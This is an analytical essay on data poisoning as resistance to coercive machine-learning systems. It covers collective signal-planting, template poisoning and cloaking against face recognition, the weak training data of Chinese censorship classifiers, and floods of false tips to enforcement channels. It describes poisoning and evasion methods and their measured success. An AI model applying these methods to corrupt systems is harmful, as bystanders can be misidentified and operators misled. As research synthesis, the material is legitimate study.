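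The fans also needed less inside knowledge than the borrowers. Ideally, they would find rare songs by counting how often each song appears in the service's training data. The researchers instead used public Spotify play counts collected in 2024, although the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A group with 1% of the playlists still achieved more than 85% of the effect it would have had with full information, and a group with 0.1% achieved about half. Operators of coercive systems are less likely to publish comparable data.

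The service would have little reason to notice, because its recommendations were almost as accurate as before. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found no sign in the old playlists that anyone was already using these methods. The fans, like the borrowers and freelancers, were simulated, and every member followed the instructions exactly.

### Mistakes and rival groups

Real people misread instructions, so Karan and colleagues repeated the CV experiment with members who used the wrong character or put it in the wrong places. In some settings, these mistakes cut the success rate from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group that controlled 0.25% of the CVs and made mistakes in 10% of them did better than a group twice its size that made mistakes in 40%. The larger group still had more correct CVs, 0.30% of the total against 0.225%, so its incorrect CVs must have weakened the effect of the correct ones.

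Karan and colleagues explain this by adding a term to their formula to account for people who supply conflicting data. In the earlier example, 10,000 members had a guaranteed success rate of 90.1%. Suppose a second group of 10,000 forms, and a quarter of its CVs carry the first group's signal with a rival label. The first group's guarantee falls to about 65%, and the second group may not know it is doing this.

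In experiments for *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group's success rate fell from nearly 100% to nearly 25% when another group acted at the same time. Later work is meant to help such groups plan. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) distinguishes each group's success from their combined success, which matters for a movement whose local branches share a broad aim but choose their own methods. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) provides guarantees that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies. These guarantees held in tests on artificial data and US Census data.

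### Predicting success before taking part

People who take a risk by changing their data will want to know beforehand whether it is likely to work. They can't calculate that from the original formula, because they don't know how common their signal is in everyone else's data. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) showed how members can estimate this by pooling their own records.

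The estimate improves as the number of members, n, grows. With 95% confidence, the error in a single measured share is at most the square root of 1.5/n, which is about 12 percentage points for 100 people and 1.2 for 10,000. A group with 1% of a platform's users can therefore plan better on a large platform than on a small one.

The predictions tend to overestimate how many participants a group needs. In a simulation of a car-rating site with a million users, the group wanted the model to rate certain SUVs "Poor". The calculated requirement was about 100,000 participants, but just under 50,000 were enough. A group that relied on the calculation might give up on a plan that would have worked.

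The method also assumes that members resemble everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who join a campaign against SUVs probably own fewer of them, so their pooled records would be unrepresentative. Dissidents trying to estimate what ordinary citizens' data look like would have the same problem.

### Differential privacy as an obstacle

An operator can limit a group's influence by training with differential privacy, which restricts how much any one person's data can change the model. Operators usually do this by capping each example's effect and adding random noise. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) applies Hardt and colleagues' framework to operators that train this way.

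The mathematical guarantee weakens quickly as a group grows. If one person's data can make any given result at most 10% more likely, ten people acting together could make it up to 2.6 times as likely, and 100 people up to about 14,000 times, at which point the guarantee rules out almost nothing. In practice, the noise may still outweigh a small group's influence, but it also tends to make the model less accurate. Accuracy would probably drop most on rare patterns, which may be what a police force wants its model to find.

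### Systems that people cannot leave

In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's model of competition, a firm has the most power over people's behaviour when it is a monopoly, and less when people have alternatives. Customers of a music service can cancel their subscriptions, but someone whom the police monitor can't put pressure on the operator by threatening to leave. The operator can't easily get rid of resisters either. Spotify could close resisters' accounts, but a police force that ignored their data would be giving up on watching the people it most wants to watch.

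People under surveillance often cannot see what the system decides about them. A borrower learns that the bank refused the loan, and a freelancer may be able to check which skills the website lists, but someone whom a police system scores may never find out the score. Without this information, a group cannot easily tell whether its signal works or whether another group is cancelling it out. The lack of information also undermines the method for predicting success, which requires members to know their own labels.

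The operator's labelling rules can make up for some of this. The invented police force labels posts "harmless" by default, so the group's members could link a signal to that label just by using it in mild posts. Linking a signal to "threat" would take more work, because they would also have to report one another.

Recruitment may be the harder problem. Hardt and colleagues use a simple model of self-interest in which joining pays only if:

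S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

Here c is the burden of joining, on a scale where complete success brings a benefit of 1, and γ is the fraction of the benefit that non-members also receive. If γ is 0.5 and c is 0.3, joining is worthwhile once the success rate passes 60%. If c is 0.6, joining is never worthwhile, because the success rate would have to exceed 100%. Possible punishment raises c. General sabotage makes γ equal to 1 because everyone benefits equally from a broken system, so only people willing to take risks for others would join. A secret signal brings γ close to zero, which gives people a selfish reason to take part.

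But a signal that protects its users has to stay secret, and every new member could reveal it. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 members in the earlier example are police infiltrators who submit the signal with a rival label. The guaranteed success rate falls only from 90.1% to 77.9%, according to Karan and colleagues' formula. A single informer could do far more damage by telling the operator what the signal is. The operator could then delete every example that contains it, and a signal rare enough to work with few people would also identify them.

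## Face recognition that updates itself

Faces change as people age, grow beards or start wearing glasses, so some face recognition systems automatically add new pictures of a person to those they already have. Anyone who can get a misleading picture added can therefore influence which faces the system accepts later. People can also try to mislead a system earlier, by altering their photos before posting them online. In experiments, automatic updating helped attackers who submitted misleading pictures to the system, but it mostly helped the operator against people who altered their online photos.

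### From a face to a list of numbers

A typical system finds the face in a picture, then rotates, scales and crops it so that the eyes, nose and mouth sit in standard positions. A neural network turns the result into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Engineers train the network to give similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. The trained network also works on people who weren't in its training data. To add someone, the operator only has to run a picture of them through the network and store the list.

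The stored data for one person are called a template. A phone checks whether a new face matches its owner's template, which is called verification. A police search is usually identification, which means comparing a face with a gallery of known people to find out who it is.

*Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?* (2020) describes the traditional way to update a gallery, which is to add a new picture if it is close enough to a person's template. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, report that Apple's Face ID can add a picture after a successful login, or after a failed one if the user promptly enters the right passcode. Microsoft's Windows Hello asks for a PIN or password before it updates. *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems* (2012) warned that a template can absorb impostors' data, drift away from its owner and then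 match more impostors.

### Leading a template towards another face

Lovisotto and colleagues designed an attack that lets one person log in as another. The attacker can stand in front of the camera and has one photo of the owner, but cannot see or edit the template. The attacker's bare face would be rejected, so they wear glasses with a coloured pattern calculated to make the network's output resemble the owner's. The system accepts the picture and adds it to the template. The attacker repeats this with glasses that change their appearance a little less each time, until the system accepts their bare face. Kloft and Laskov's attack on the intrusion detector worked the same way, using network traffic instead of a face.

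The researchers simulated this for 1,000 pairs of attackers and owners by drawing the glasses onto photographs. Each template started with ten pictures. An attack succeeded if the system then accepted more than half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. When the attacker knew the network, over 70% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts. The speed depended heavily on how the system compared a new face with the template, as these ranges for three networks show:

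| The system compares a new face with | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average of the stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| the closest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

If a system averages ten stored pictures, adding another moves the average only an eleventh of the way towards the new picture. But if the system compares each face with the closest stored picture, a single poisoned picture lets in every face that resembles it, however many genuine pictures the template holds.

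When the attacker did not know the network and designed the glasses on a different one, the success rate fell to about 15%. Even that may be too high, because the attacker could still use the real system to practise on other people's templates. Real glasses, cameras and lighting would also make the attack harder.

The owner would probably notice nothing, because the system still accepted the owner about as often as before. Strangers' chances of getting in also hardly changed. Kloft and Laskov's rule of stopping when false alarms rise would therefore not have helped much.

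Lovisotto and colleagues built a different detector, based on the direction of each update. Let d₁ and d₂ be the directions from the centre of the owner's pictures to two consecutive additions. The detector calculates:

cos θ = (d₁ · d₂) / (|d₁| × |d₂|)

The score is 1 if both additions lie in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Poisoned pictures score high because they all lie in roughly the same direction, towards the attacker's face. The detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second picture, when the system still accepted the attacker less than 6% of the time.

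Honest changes can have a direction too. Pictures of a man with a new moustache, for example, may all differ from his old ones in the same direction. In tests with over a million honest updates, the researchers set the detector to reject the same share of honest updates as it missed of poisoned ones. That share, called the equal error rate, was 7% to 14%. Glasses, especially sunglasses, caused the most trouble. Rejecting honest updates matters because updating is meant to handle changes such as new glasses and beards. The attackers also did not try to evade the detector. Since it compares consecutive additions, an attacker who let the owner log in between attempts might do better.

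### What would change on a police watch list

This study concerns impersonation on a login system, where the attacker wants to match someone else's template, whereas most people on a police watch list want to stop matching their own. Adding misleading pictures does little for them, because the original pictures remain and still match. In the login experiments, the attack was hard to notice because the owner could still log in, but a person on a watch list who still matched their own template would have failed to hide.

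Hiding would be easier if the system discarded old pictures. Lovisotto and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a system that did. Each template started with five pictures, and the system rejected the template's real owner more than 40% of the time after five poisoned pictures and more than 90% after ten. A police force could prevent this by never deleting the original photo.

A wanted person would also have to match the template with every poisoned picture, and each match might alert the police. A phone unlocks when an attempt works, but a street camera gives no such feedback.

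Making the system match the wrong people would be easier. Someone could shift a listed person's template towards a stranger's face, and the police might then stop the stranger. This would harm the stranger even if the operator didn't mind the mistake.

### Photos cloaked before posting

Some companies build face recognition galleries by collecting photos from the web without asking the people in them. Cloaking tools let people alter their photos slightly before posting, so that these galleries hold misleading data about them. This is poisoning because the system uses that data to identify people in later pictures.

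The best-known tool is Fawkes, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) designed at the University of Chicago. It picks another person whose face produces a very different output from the user's in a neural network, then adjusts the pixels of the user's photo so that its output moves towards that person's. A limit on visible changes keeps the photo looking almost normal. If a company stores the altered photo, an ordinary picture of the user from a street camera should match someone else. Shan and colleagues reported protection above 95%, and 100% in tests on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

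In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) tested Fawkes on a much larger gallery and found it far less effective. Amazon's service correctly identified 93.7% of pictures of unprotected people and 77.5% of pictures of Fawkes users. The right name was among the service's 50 closest matches for 94.9% of pictures of Fawkes users. The researchers consider this second measure more realistic because police often compile a list of suspects. Their own tool, LowKey, reduced Amazon's rates to 0.6% for the closest match and 2.4% for the top 50. Microsoft's service identified 74.2% of pictures of Fawkes users and 0.1% of those of LowKey users.

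LowKey calculates its changes against four networks at once and accounts for how a real system finds and crops the face. These two features probably explain much of its advantage on services whose inner workings its designers could not see.

### Why the operator has the last move

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that no cloaking tool can protect people for long. Once a company has copied a photo, the user can't change that copy. The company can keep it and try every new network that researchers develop, so the cloak has to fool all of them.

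A better cloak does not restore people's protection, because it covers only new photos. A company that finds a way to read the old ones can ignore everything posted later, because faces change slowly. A system that learned someone's face at 20 can still recognise them at 30. The argument is weaker for the hypothetical police force's threat classifier, which needs recent posts to keep up with new slang.

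The researchers tested this on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each test, one person cloaked all their online photos, and the researchers checked whether the system could recognise that person in ordinary photos. They repeated each test with 20 different people.

The researchers first simulated a company that switches to another network. The original Fawkes, which people had downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021, substantially raised the error rate of only the network it was designed against. An update that month made another network fail 100% of the time but did not work against a network called MagFace. LowKey worked against MagFace, but not against a version of OpenAI's general image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. The adapted model's error rate was 16% on LowKey users, compared with about 8% on people with no protection.

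These results show that a cloak can fail against a network its designers did not plan for, though that network isn't always newer than the cloak. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before the Fawkes update that failed against it, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey.

A separate test on pictures of ordinary objects gives better evidence of how well altered pictures fool newer networks. The researchers altered pictures to fool four networks available in 2015. Those networks' accuracy fell from 93% to 0%, counting an answer as correct if it was among the top five guesses. On the same altered pictures, a network from December 2015 scored 36% and one from October 2020 scored 86%.

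Radiya-Dixit and colleagues next simulated a company that trains its model to defeat the cloaks. Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photos, had already suggested something similar. Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's designers, replied in UChicago CS's 2020 announcement that training on cloaked photos would corrupt Clearview's model, because the company would not know which photos were cloaked. The researchers avoided this problem by running public photos through the cloaking tools themselves, which gave them a cloaked and an ordinary version of each picture. They then trained a network to treat both versions alike.

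Before this training, the network failed to recognise 55% to 77% of test pictures of people who used the tools, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, it recognised cloak users as well as it recognised the average person. A tool that added secret, random changes for each user might make this training harder, but the company could still wait for a better network.

The researchers also trained a detector that identified cloaked photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so it rarely flagged an ordinary photo or missed a cloaked one. An operator could use it to discard cloaked photos. Police could also use it to find people who are trying to avoid recognition, which would make cloaking riskier than doing nothing.

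Even a perfect cloak would come too late for many people, because they already have uncloaked photos online. Zhao expected that cloaked photos would eventually outnumber a person's older ones and that the protection would then take effect. But a system that looks for the closest picture can identify someone from an uncloaked photo even if most of their photos are cloaked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single uncloaked photo greatly weakened the protection. When someone cloaked half their photos with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one, a network that the new version had completely fooled made errors only 6% of the time.

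The tests used tidy pictures of celebrities and only one cloak user at a time, which may have made recognition easier than in practice. The timing argument does not depend on those details, but it assumes that the company keeps the photos, knows whose they are, and eventually gets a network that can recognize the cloaked faces.

Retraining can therefore remove the effect of poisoning even when the poisoned data stay in the system. Whether it does depends on who acts last. The company can choose its network after the user has posted the photo, but the login attacker can choose each new pair of glasses after seeing whether the last pair worked.

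### Newer cloaks

Fawkes was still available several years after its release, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition*, and researchers have kept designing new cloaks. *AuraMask* (2026) describes visible photo filters that worked as well as LowKey and better than Fawkes on the networks tested. But those networks were several years old, so the results provide little evidence about the timing argument.

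Many published tests also make cloaks look more effective than they are. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined 13 methods for protecting photos and found only one whose designers had tested it on properly aligned faces. Most of the other designers shrank the whole photo or cropped it roughly, though the researchers knew of no real system that does either. Resizing a face differently from the test can blur or shift the precise pixel changes that make up a cloak.

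On four standard networks, one common method stopped the system from matching 54.8% of photos in the usual test, but only 24.4% after proper alignment. On three newer networks, its success fell from 40.9% to 1.9%. The usual test predicted 72% protection against the commercial service Face++, but the actual figure was 13.1%.

Much of this loss was avoidable. When the researchers included alignment in the design of the cloak, as LowKey's designers had done in 2021, the same method protected 74.6% of photos on the standard networks and 47.3% on the newer ones. Their own stronger method protected 98.2% and 83.9%. The researchers did not retest Fawkes or LowKey in these comparisons.

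*Unlearnable Faces* (2026) reports a similar problem with photos altered to stop a new network from learning faces at all. Two older methods reduced the network's accuracy from 70% to 7.4% and 18% when it trained on full-size pictures. When the pictures were cropped and resized in the ordinary way, accuracy rose to 69–75%. A newer method kept accuracy below 10% on four networks, even after cropping.

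Well-designed cloaks can therefore still defeat current networks, but these tests cannot show whether a photo cloaked today will be protected in five years.

### Galleries that add their own matches

An operator may not need a better network to recognise people who cloak their photos. In *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a system that adds every photo it recognises to the person's template, then searches the remaining photos again. They started with a single cloaked photo of one celebrity. Without these updates, the system found 9.37% of that person's ordinary photos when the first photo was cloaked with LowKey, and about 39% when it was cloaked with Fawkes. Updating the template raised both figures to almost 99%.

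The system needed only a few lucky matches, because once it had added one ordinary photo, it could use that photo instead of the cloaked one to find others. Here, updating without review repaired poisoned records, using the same rule that let impostors into the login system.

The main figures come from a test with one person, and the system always picked the most similar person in the gallery, however weak the resemblance. A street camera mostly records people who are not on any list, so the system would need a minimum similarity to avoid matching all of them to someone. A higher minimum would also make the first lucky match less likely.

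Fan and colleagues designed a cloak that varies more from photo to photo, which raised protection against the self-updating system by more than 40%. The cloak protects photos that people post but does not alter pictures taken by street cameras.

None of these studies examined a deployed police system or established whether any police force lets software add matches to its gallery without an officer's approval. Police also have access to galleries that grow in another way. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that companies collect photos from the web and make the resulting systems available to law enforcement. People can influence these galleries through the photos they post, but the timing argument applies most directly to them. UChicago CS stated that Fawkes has no effect on models built from legitimately obtained images, such as those used by police. If a gallery contains only photos taken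 by officers, its targets have little opportunity to poison it.

A police system that did add its own matches could go wrong even if nobody tried to poison it. Suppose it compares 10,000 passers-by a day with a list of 500 people and wrongly reports a match in one comparison in a million. It would make five million comparisons and about five false matches a day. If it added them all, its gallery would gain about 1,800 pictures of the wrong people in a year, and many of those people would match again the next time they walked past.

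## Censorship systems trained on what citizens write

Chinese social media platforms routinely use AI to decide which posts people may see. These systems are trained on posts written by the people they censor. Those users have changed the training data a great deal by keeping quiet or choosing their words carefully, mostly without intending sabotage.

### How past deletions train a censor

The simplest automatic censorship systems don't learn. According to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, platforms generally check every post against a list of banned keywords. Someone has to add each new term, and matching keywords doesn't distinguish a call to protest from a harmless post that uses the same word. A classifier can weigh all the words in a post together, and a platform can train one on its own past decisions by labeling posts its censors deleted "delete" and posts that stayed up "allow".

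Researchers have built similar classifiers to study what Weibo, a Chinese service much like Twitter, removes. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) describes a typical method. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program first splits each post into words. The next step gives each word a weight, using variations on a standard formula:

weight = (uses of the word in the post) × ln(all posts / posts containing the word)

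Rarer words get more weight. In a collection of a million posts, a word that occurs once in a post gets a weight of 2.3 if it appears in 100,000 posts and 9.2 if it appears in only 100. A regression model then learns which words make deletion more likely. The researchers also considered BERT, a neural network that has already learned from a large body of general text and takes account of the words around each word.

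Such classifiers can work fairly well. The one in *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship* (2020) predicted Weibo's deletions significantly better than people without expert knowledge. But Weibo's deletions depend on more than topic. *Assessing Post Deletion in Sina Weibo* (2019) sorted posts into 14 categories and found that sentiment was the only sign of deletion that held across topics. Weibo often deleted posts about protests and less often deleted posts about rainstorms, and the researchers concluded that timing and context matter too. A model trained on last month's deletions can therefore be wrong this month even if people still write the same way.

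Users change how they write, using puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones. Suppose they replace a banned phrase with an ordinary word, which then appears each week in 20,000 harmless posts and 1,000 coded ones. Until a censor notices, all the coded posts enter the training data labelled "allow". After that, banning the word would remove 20 harmless posts for every coded one. Retraining on corrected labels might teach the model to distinguish the two uses by context, but users may have switched to another word by then. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that this forces governments to retrain continually, which large surveillance bureaucracies struggle to sustain.

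### Yang's experiment

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, studied what happens when people avoid sensitive subjects altogether. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he argues that repression removes useful information from the data a censor's AI learns from, so more repression makes the AI worse at censoring. He calls this the "authoritarian data problem".

Yang started with 10 million Chinese social media posts from the beginning of the Covid-19 pandemic. Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* explains that he could treat them as fairly candid because platforms did not yet have to censor certain posts about the pandemic. He also obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to decide which posts were politically sensitive, and used it to identify which of the 10 million the company would now block. He then varied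 how much users hid or falsified their views, and measured how well an AI trained on the resulting data could censor.

The censorship model's accuracy fell as repression increased, and it fell most in a simulated crisis, when people stopped hiding their views. Farrell (2023) reports in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that adding more posts of the same kind improved accuracy only negligibly. If people with a certain grievance never post about it, collecting ten times as many posts won't reveal it. Adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly, but Pluralistic reports that the model was still far less accurate than one trained on the complete, candid data.

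Neither Yang's abstract nor these two accounts give the size of the fall in accuracy. The size matters because a drop from 95% to 90% would be a nuisance to a censor, while a drop to 60% may make the system useless in an emergency.

A crisis would be the hardest time for a censorship model. Suppose a phrase is 20 times as common in unwanted posts, meaning those the censor wants to delete, as in other posts. If one post in 1,000 is unwanted, a post containing the phrase has about a 2% chance of being unwanted. If one post in ten is unwanted, as might happen during mass protests, the chance is 69%. A model trained in quiet times would still estimate 2%. The operator could correct for this by deleting posts with lower scores, but that would not help with candid phrases the model has never seen.

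The "candid" posts in the experiment were probably not entirely candid, because people who had lived with censorship for decades may have been cautious even before the pandemic became a forbidden subject. The company's model, which supplied the correct answers, may also have learned from self-censored posts. If so, the experiment measures how closely a new model agrees with an imperfect one. It also compares models with one another, and does not show how many unwanted posts Chinese platforms miss.

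The underlying distortion does appear in real text, though. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, with embeddings trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The two sets linked very different adjectives to democracy, freedom, collective action and figures from Chinese history.

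### Silence, code and planted posts

Self-censorship can change far more of the training data than the 10% share or 250 documents that other poisoners needed. A whole population can do it without recruiting anyone, agreeing on a signal or even knowing that a model exists. Admission checks can't catch the change because they only screen posts that people submit and can't restore the ones people withhold.

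Citizens can deprive a censorship system of training data by staying silent, but silence is what the censor wants. Daymude (2025), who studies self-censorship as a strategic choice, notes that people who moderate their own speech to avoid punishment give the authority an implicit form of control. A government whose citizens never mention a massacre doesn't need an accurate classifier for posts about it. The classifier's inaccuracy harms the government only if citizens all start posting about the massacre at once.

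Writing in code is closer to resistance than self-censorship is, because the message still gets through. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022) surveyed 526 Weibo users and found that they censored themselves differently depending on the topic and on whether they were posting, reposting or commenting. The users also had various ways of getting around the censors. People write in code to evade censorship, and they spoil the training data only as a side effect.

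Planting false examples is deliberate poisoning. For example, a group might use a patriotic slogan in so many forbidden posts that the filter starts deleting the slogan everywhere. Users might also poison a filter through the reports they file. Zhao and Hu, in *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo’s Community-driven Content Moderation System*, analysed 11 million public cases from 2012 to 2021 in which users reported posts. In some of these cases, other users served as jurors. It is unclear whether Weibo trains a classifier on the decisions, but if it does, users are supplying labels as well as posts.

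There seems to be no documented case of citizens organising to plant false examples in a Chinese censor's training data. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe people wearing masks, using coded language and moving to private chats, but not planting false data. Anyone who succeeded would have good reason to keep quiet, and a platform that caught them might not publicise it, so the lack of documented cases doesn't prove that nobody has tried. Still, the best-known evidence that bad data weakens coercive AI doesn't show deliberate sabotage.

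The closest dissidents have come to proposing a deliberate campaign is a plan to withhold data. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that Chinese citizens on Western platforms write as plainly as possible and avoid the wordplay common inside China, so that censors can't collect it as training data. Yang's results point to a drawback, because plain, candid Chinese posts on Twitter were the data that improved his model. Following Law's advice would keep the wordplay from the censors but give them more plain posts to train on.

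The government and its contractors also fill the platforms with insincere posts. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026) describes an industry of private firms, worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, that flood platforms with propaganda. These posts are meant to influence readers, so they aren't poisoning by the definition used here, but they can still mislead a model. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) points out that programmers may struggle to separate them from genuine discussion.

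### What China's censorship AI does well

Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, describes the censors' AI as powerful, though he has no reason to flatter them. It scans huge amounts of text, pictures and video as people post them, and it can block material before anyone sees it. He gives an example from September 2025, when a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Talk of "150 years old" surged on Chinese platforms and then disappeared. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The joke stayed visible on the sender's computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

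That censorship is fast and thorough, but adding a keyword by hand could have achieved the same result. If so, the example shows that the authoritarian data problem matters little for a subject censors already know about, because they can ban a word without thousands of training posts.

Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, provide better evidence on the AI itself. They tested a system that a leading Chinese internet company sells to others, comparing its decisions with those of conventional human-led censorship and checking how it handled attempts to avoid keywords. The two sets of decisions differed notably. They concluded that the system is mainly useful for profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which complements other methods of control. A system can do that well even if its decisions on individual posts often differ from a human censor's.

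Law writes that AI makes the first pass and human reviewers decide ambiguous cases. Leaked documents about systems that China exports describe a similar arrangement, in which software flags suspicious users or traffic, and analysts review the alerts and adjust the software's sensitivity. Law does not say whether anyone inspects the training data or tests each new model. Since March 2022, major platforms have had to register recommendation systems that can affect public opinion and report any changes. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that big updates can trigger security reviews. Chinese censorship is therefore not a clear case of unreviewed retraining, even though citizens supply the data.

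This labour costs money, and Law considers it unclear whether AI has reduced the cost. He cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, about 12% more than its official military budget. That figure covers far more than censorship. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations also keep watch on people. A reader commenting on Farrell's article argued that such informants had served the regime well enough since 1949, and that it could manage without good social media data. A blind spot in the classifier is less dangerous to a government that has other ways of learning what people say.

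### The autocrat's calibration dilemma

Even a classifier with good data gives only a score, so its operator has to choose a threshold above which the state acts. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". Raising the threshold spares more innocent people, whose punishment breeds resentment, but misses more real threats.

They argue that the rarity of dissidents makes the choice especially hard. In one example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a population in which one person in 10,000 is a real threat. Among a million people, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag 9,999 other people, so only about one flag in 102 would be right. Checking every flag by hand would use up the time that automation was supposed to save, and acting on every flag would multiply the mistakes.

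Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they also say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. If a better model cut wrongful flags from 1% of innocent people to 0.01%, it would wrongly flag about 100 people instead of 9,999, and half of its flags would be right. The operator would still have to pick a threshold, but the trade-off would be much less severe. Their argument that people adapt is harder to answer, because a model that was accurate on last year's behaviour may become less accurate once people know what it looks for. They add that local officials hide or inflate the figures they report to their superiors, and that companies overstate how reliable their products are.

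The dilemma is also milder for censorship than for predicting who will rebel. Unwanted posts are probably much more common than dangerous dissidents, and wrongly deleting a post usually causes less anger than wrongly detaining its author. A censor can therefore set a low threshold for deletion and tolerate many false positives. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule when it filters content with predictable cues, identifies people already on file, or sorts leads for human officers.

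As evidence, they describe "threshold whiplash", in which the Chinese government tightens control and then abruptly loosens it. Their main example is the pandemic health code, a phone app that rated people green, yellow or red and could confine them to their homes. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. That November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no forbidden words to detect, and on 7 December the government eased its pandemic rules. These events show how rigid control can provoke a backlash, but they are weaker evidence about AI thresholds. The Henan officials misused the system on purpose, and the government relaxed a health policy while still detaining protesters and suppressing discussion of them.

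Anastasopoulos and Lian also think that governments benefit from exaggerating what their AI can do, since people who believe it sees everything will censor themselves. They call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They want democracies to expose the bluff by publicising the technology's failures. The bluff would worsen the data problem by making people hide more. Exposing it might free people to speak, but their candid posts would then help train the next model.

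### Language models that learned elsewhere

Yang's argument applies most clearly to a classifier that has to learn to recognize dissent from domestic posts. A large language model may not need those posts, because it can learn about strikes, corruption and banned historical events from foreign books and websites. A censor can then describe the forbidden subject in a written instruction, perhaps with a few examples. Yang and Roberts (2023) themselves warned in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable to repressive AI, and the Twitter result supports that warning.

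The evidence since then is mixed. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes Chinese AI systems that beat the best American models on some benchmarks, and finds that developers increasingly build political requirements into AI systems themselves. So Chinese censors can draw on very capable models. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* credits private firms with a technical precision that the state lacks, and the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes such firms as a structural part of the censorship system. Neither finding shows that the firms' precision comes from foreign training data. The system that Cao and colleagues tested in 2025 still made noticeably different decisions from human censors.

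Law doubts that foreign data can close the gap, because political talk inside China differs so much from that on Western platforms. Foreign workers hired to write sensitive examples would also miss much of the slang. He cites simulations in which added data did not make up for the biased data, but these may include Yang's, so they may not be independent support.

Models trained on broad data also absorb censored text. Yang notes that Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries and the Chinese-language Wikipedia about 1.3 million, and that ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more when asked in Chinese than in English. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to produce answers that match the state's position. This bias may not help dissidents much, because a model can repeat the official view of a protest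 and still recognise a post that contradicts it. A censor may even prefer a model with this bias.

Yang still argues in a 2025 abstract that more data cannot easily solve the problem. His dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, concludes, partly from experiments on open-source language models, that authoritarian politics both enhance and limit AI's usefulness for repression. A more direct test would be to give a current language model posts from a real crisis and written rules, but no examples of past Chinese deletions, and compare its choices with those of experienced censors. Repeating the test with examples of those deletions would show how much the model still needed them.

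Language models can probably recognize much of the dissent that people write in plain words, and less of what they write in new slang. But a censor who works out what a new term means can add it to the model's instructions without retraining the model. Citizens could still evade such a system, but if it no longer trained on their posts, they would have far less chance to poison it.

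## False reports to police and military systems

Deliberate poisoning of Chinese censorship systems may be undocumented, but people in the United States have openly flooded police and other enforcement bodies with junk reports. Some of these floods may have helped shut down a reporting channel, but there is no evidence that any changed an AI model.

### Floods of junk tips

During the George Floyd protests in 2020, Dallas police asked the public to send videos of illegal activity through an app called iWatch Dallas. Fans of Korean pop (K-pop) urged one another to send "fancams", clips of a favourite band member performing. On Sunday night the police announced that technical difficulties had taken the app down temporarily, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. HuffPost found it still down the next afternoon. Neither outlet could establish that the fans had caused the outage. The police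 and the app's maker did not reply to questions for the Dallas Observer's *K-Pop Fans Troll Dallas Police Trying to Arrest Protesters*. The app did not show users other people's tips, so outsiders could not tell how many fancams arrived.

A year later, people flooded a private group in Texas with false reports. In September 2021 the state banned most abortions after about six weeks and allowed lawsuits against anyone who helped with one. Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, ran a website that collected anonymous tips about violations. Ortutay and Stengle (2021) reported in *Activists protesting Texas abortion law focus their ire on this website* that young people shared videos and guides on how to flood it. Michigan Public (2021) described a bot that sent a false report about every ten seconds, or some 8,600 a day if it ran without a break. Another programmer, Jonathan Díaz, wrote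 an app that submitted invented stories at random times. Users had shared more than 1,000 of these stories, according to NPR's *GoDaddy is booting a site that sought anonymous tips about Texas abortions* (2021).

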